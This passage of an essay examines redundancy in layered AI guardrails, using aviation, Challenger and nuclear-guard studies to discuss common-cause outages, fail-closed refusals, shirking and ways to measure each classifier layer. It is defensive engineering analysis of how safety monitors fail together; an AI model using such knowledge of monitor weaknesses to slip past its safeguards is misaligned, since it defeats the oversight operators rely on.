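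Separate hosting doesn't help when the same problem reaches both hosts. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped when it flew through volcanic ash. A sudden rise in traffic could similarly disable several guardrail layers at once. According to tianpan.co, operators often give classifiers only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the classifiers overload first. Operators should run load tests with every layer on.

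The airline industry once considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. An on-call engineer who sees every layer's coverage fall to zero may likewise assume the dashboard is wrong. The instructions for responding to this alert should include a warning that all layers can fail together and a step for checking with a synthetic probe.

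People can also be a shared cause of failure. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engine planes over wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. An operator can apply this rule to guardrails by giving each layer a separate owner and allowing no account to change the settings of more than one layer.

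None of these remedies makes outages fully independent. Two clusters in different cities may still use the same login service. Engineers can find such links by disabling one shared service at a time in the test environment and recording which layers stop.

### The case against more layers

Each layer adds expense and delay. Darapaneni and colleagues note that using a language model as a judge doubles the cost. According to tianpan.co, a lightweight jailbreak detector adds roughly 15 to 40 milliseconds per check, and a dedicated moderation classifier usually takes under 90 milliseconds. These delays add up if the checks run one after another, but parallel checks take only as long as the slowest one. A new layer will usually also refuse some harmless requests.

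If the layers fail closed, an outage in any one of them stops the service. If three layers are each available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, all three are available together 99.7% of the time. The route then refuses every request for about 26 hours a year, compared with nine hours for a single layer. tianpan.co describes a recurring kind of incident in which the main model works but every request fails for forty minutes, because the classifier times out and the error-handling code turns each timeout into a refusal.

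Charles Perrow, a sociologist, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist, objected more fundamentally that redundancy can make a system less safe. As Downer recounts, Perrow argued in 1984 that the Space Shuttle had so much redundancy that even its designers could not predict how it would behave. Backups also need a mechanism to determine which part has failed, and that mechanism can fail too. In an AI service, the gateway combines the layers' verdicts, and if it ignores them, even five layers provide no protection.

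Downer illustrates the problem with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With n engines, the chance of losing the plane is

(1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.09ⁿ

The first part is the chance that at least one engine explodes, and the second is the chance that all fail without an explosion. The total is 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two and 3.9% with four. Boeing used a similar analysis, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

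Whether guardrail layers behave like these engines depends on how failures spread. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures that cause other failures from those that share an outside cause. In the beta-factor example, the cause was external, and a third layer would have left the 53 minutes almost unchanged. If a tenth of each layer's own outages instead spread to all the others, two layers would both be down for 106 minutes a year, and three would all be down for 158. Outages could spread this way if the layers run in one program and a crash in any of them stops it.

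People may also become less careful. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against simply adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he points out that people, unlike most duplicate machine parts, know that they have backup and may do less as a result, which he calls social shirking. An engineer who knows that an output classifier will check every answer may put off repairing the input classifier.

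Sagan also worries that people use added safety as a reason to take more risk. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals. The night before the 1986 launch, four senior managers at the booster manufacturer wanted to postpone it because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had stiffened both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed.

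AI companies make a similar tradeoff when they release a more capable model, such as Anthropic's Fable, because it has better safeguards. The release may be reasonable, but an outage of those safeguards is more dangerous than it would be with a weaker model.

### Replies to the objection

The aircraft example counts only the loss of the whole plane, but a guardrail layer also catches harmful requests when there is no outage. Suppose a service receives 200 harmful requests an hour, its two layers together miss 1% of them, and a third layer would halve that. The third layer would stop about 8,760 more harmful requests a year. Even if its crashes spread and left the service unprotected for another 52 minutes that year, about 170 more would get through. Running each layer as a separate program with its own time limit would prevent most of that spread.

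Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that adding guards can make each one less effective, but objects that nobody knows by how much. Sagan's model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are useless. Bunn changed only the reduction, multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. If any one guard can stop an attack and the guards succeed or fail independently, the two models give these results.

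| Guards | Subtract 15 points each | Multiply by 0.85 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

A small change in an untested assumption thus turns a collapse into a slight decline. Bunn recommends measuring the effect through exercises with mock attackers. He also suggests that a larger force can have advantages, such as having enough people to require that nobody handles a critical task alone. An operator with several engineers working on its guardrails could require two of them to approve any exemption.

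Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a guard force and supported two of Sagan's three concerns. A common-cause failure could make additional guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made such a failure worse. Excessive risk-taking alone did not make extra guards counterproductive, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common-cause failure. A simulation can't show how strong these effects are in a real organisation, but the results are another reason to deal with shared causes before adding layers.

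Few people who warn about shared failures recommend giving up on redundancy. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) found that duplicate parts rarely fail independently, but adding one generally still makes the system less likely to fail. Using identical parts saves the most on design, but a design error affects all of them.

Overlap can also make faults easier to find. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) applies an argument by Landau, a scholar of public administration, to military projects. If several teams work on the same requirement, no single team has to be perfect, and each team's work can reveal errors in the others'. Two guardrail layers that read the same traffic can likewise reveal each other's faults, just as self-assessment can reveal a broken classifier.

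Operators can also look for shirking in their test results by tracking each layer's own miss rate, along with the joint rate, from one release to the next. If the input classifier's miss rate rises from 2% to 6% while the joint rate barely changes, its owners may be relying on the other layers. The operator could then set a separate limit on that classifier's miss rate and block releases that exceed it, even when the full stack passes.
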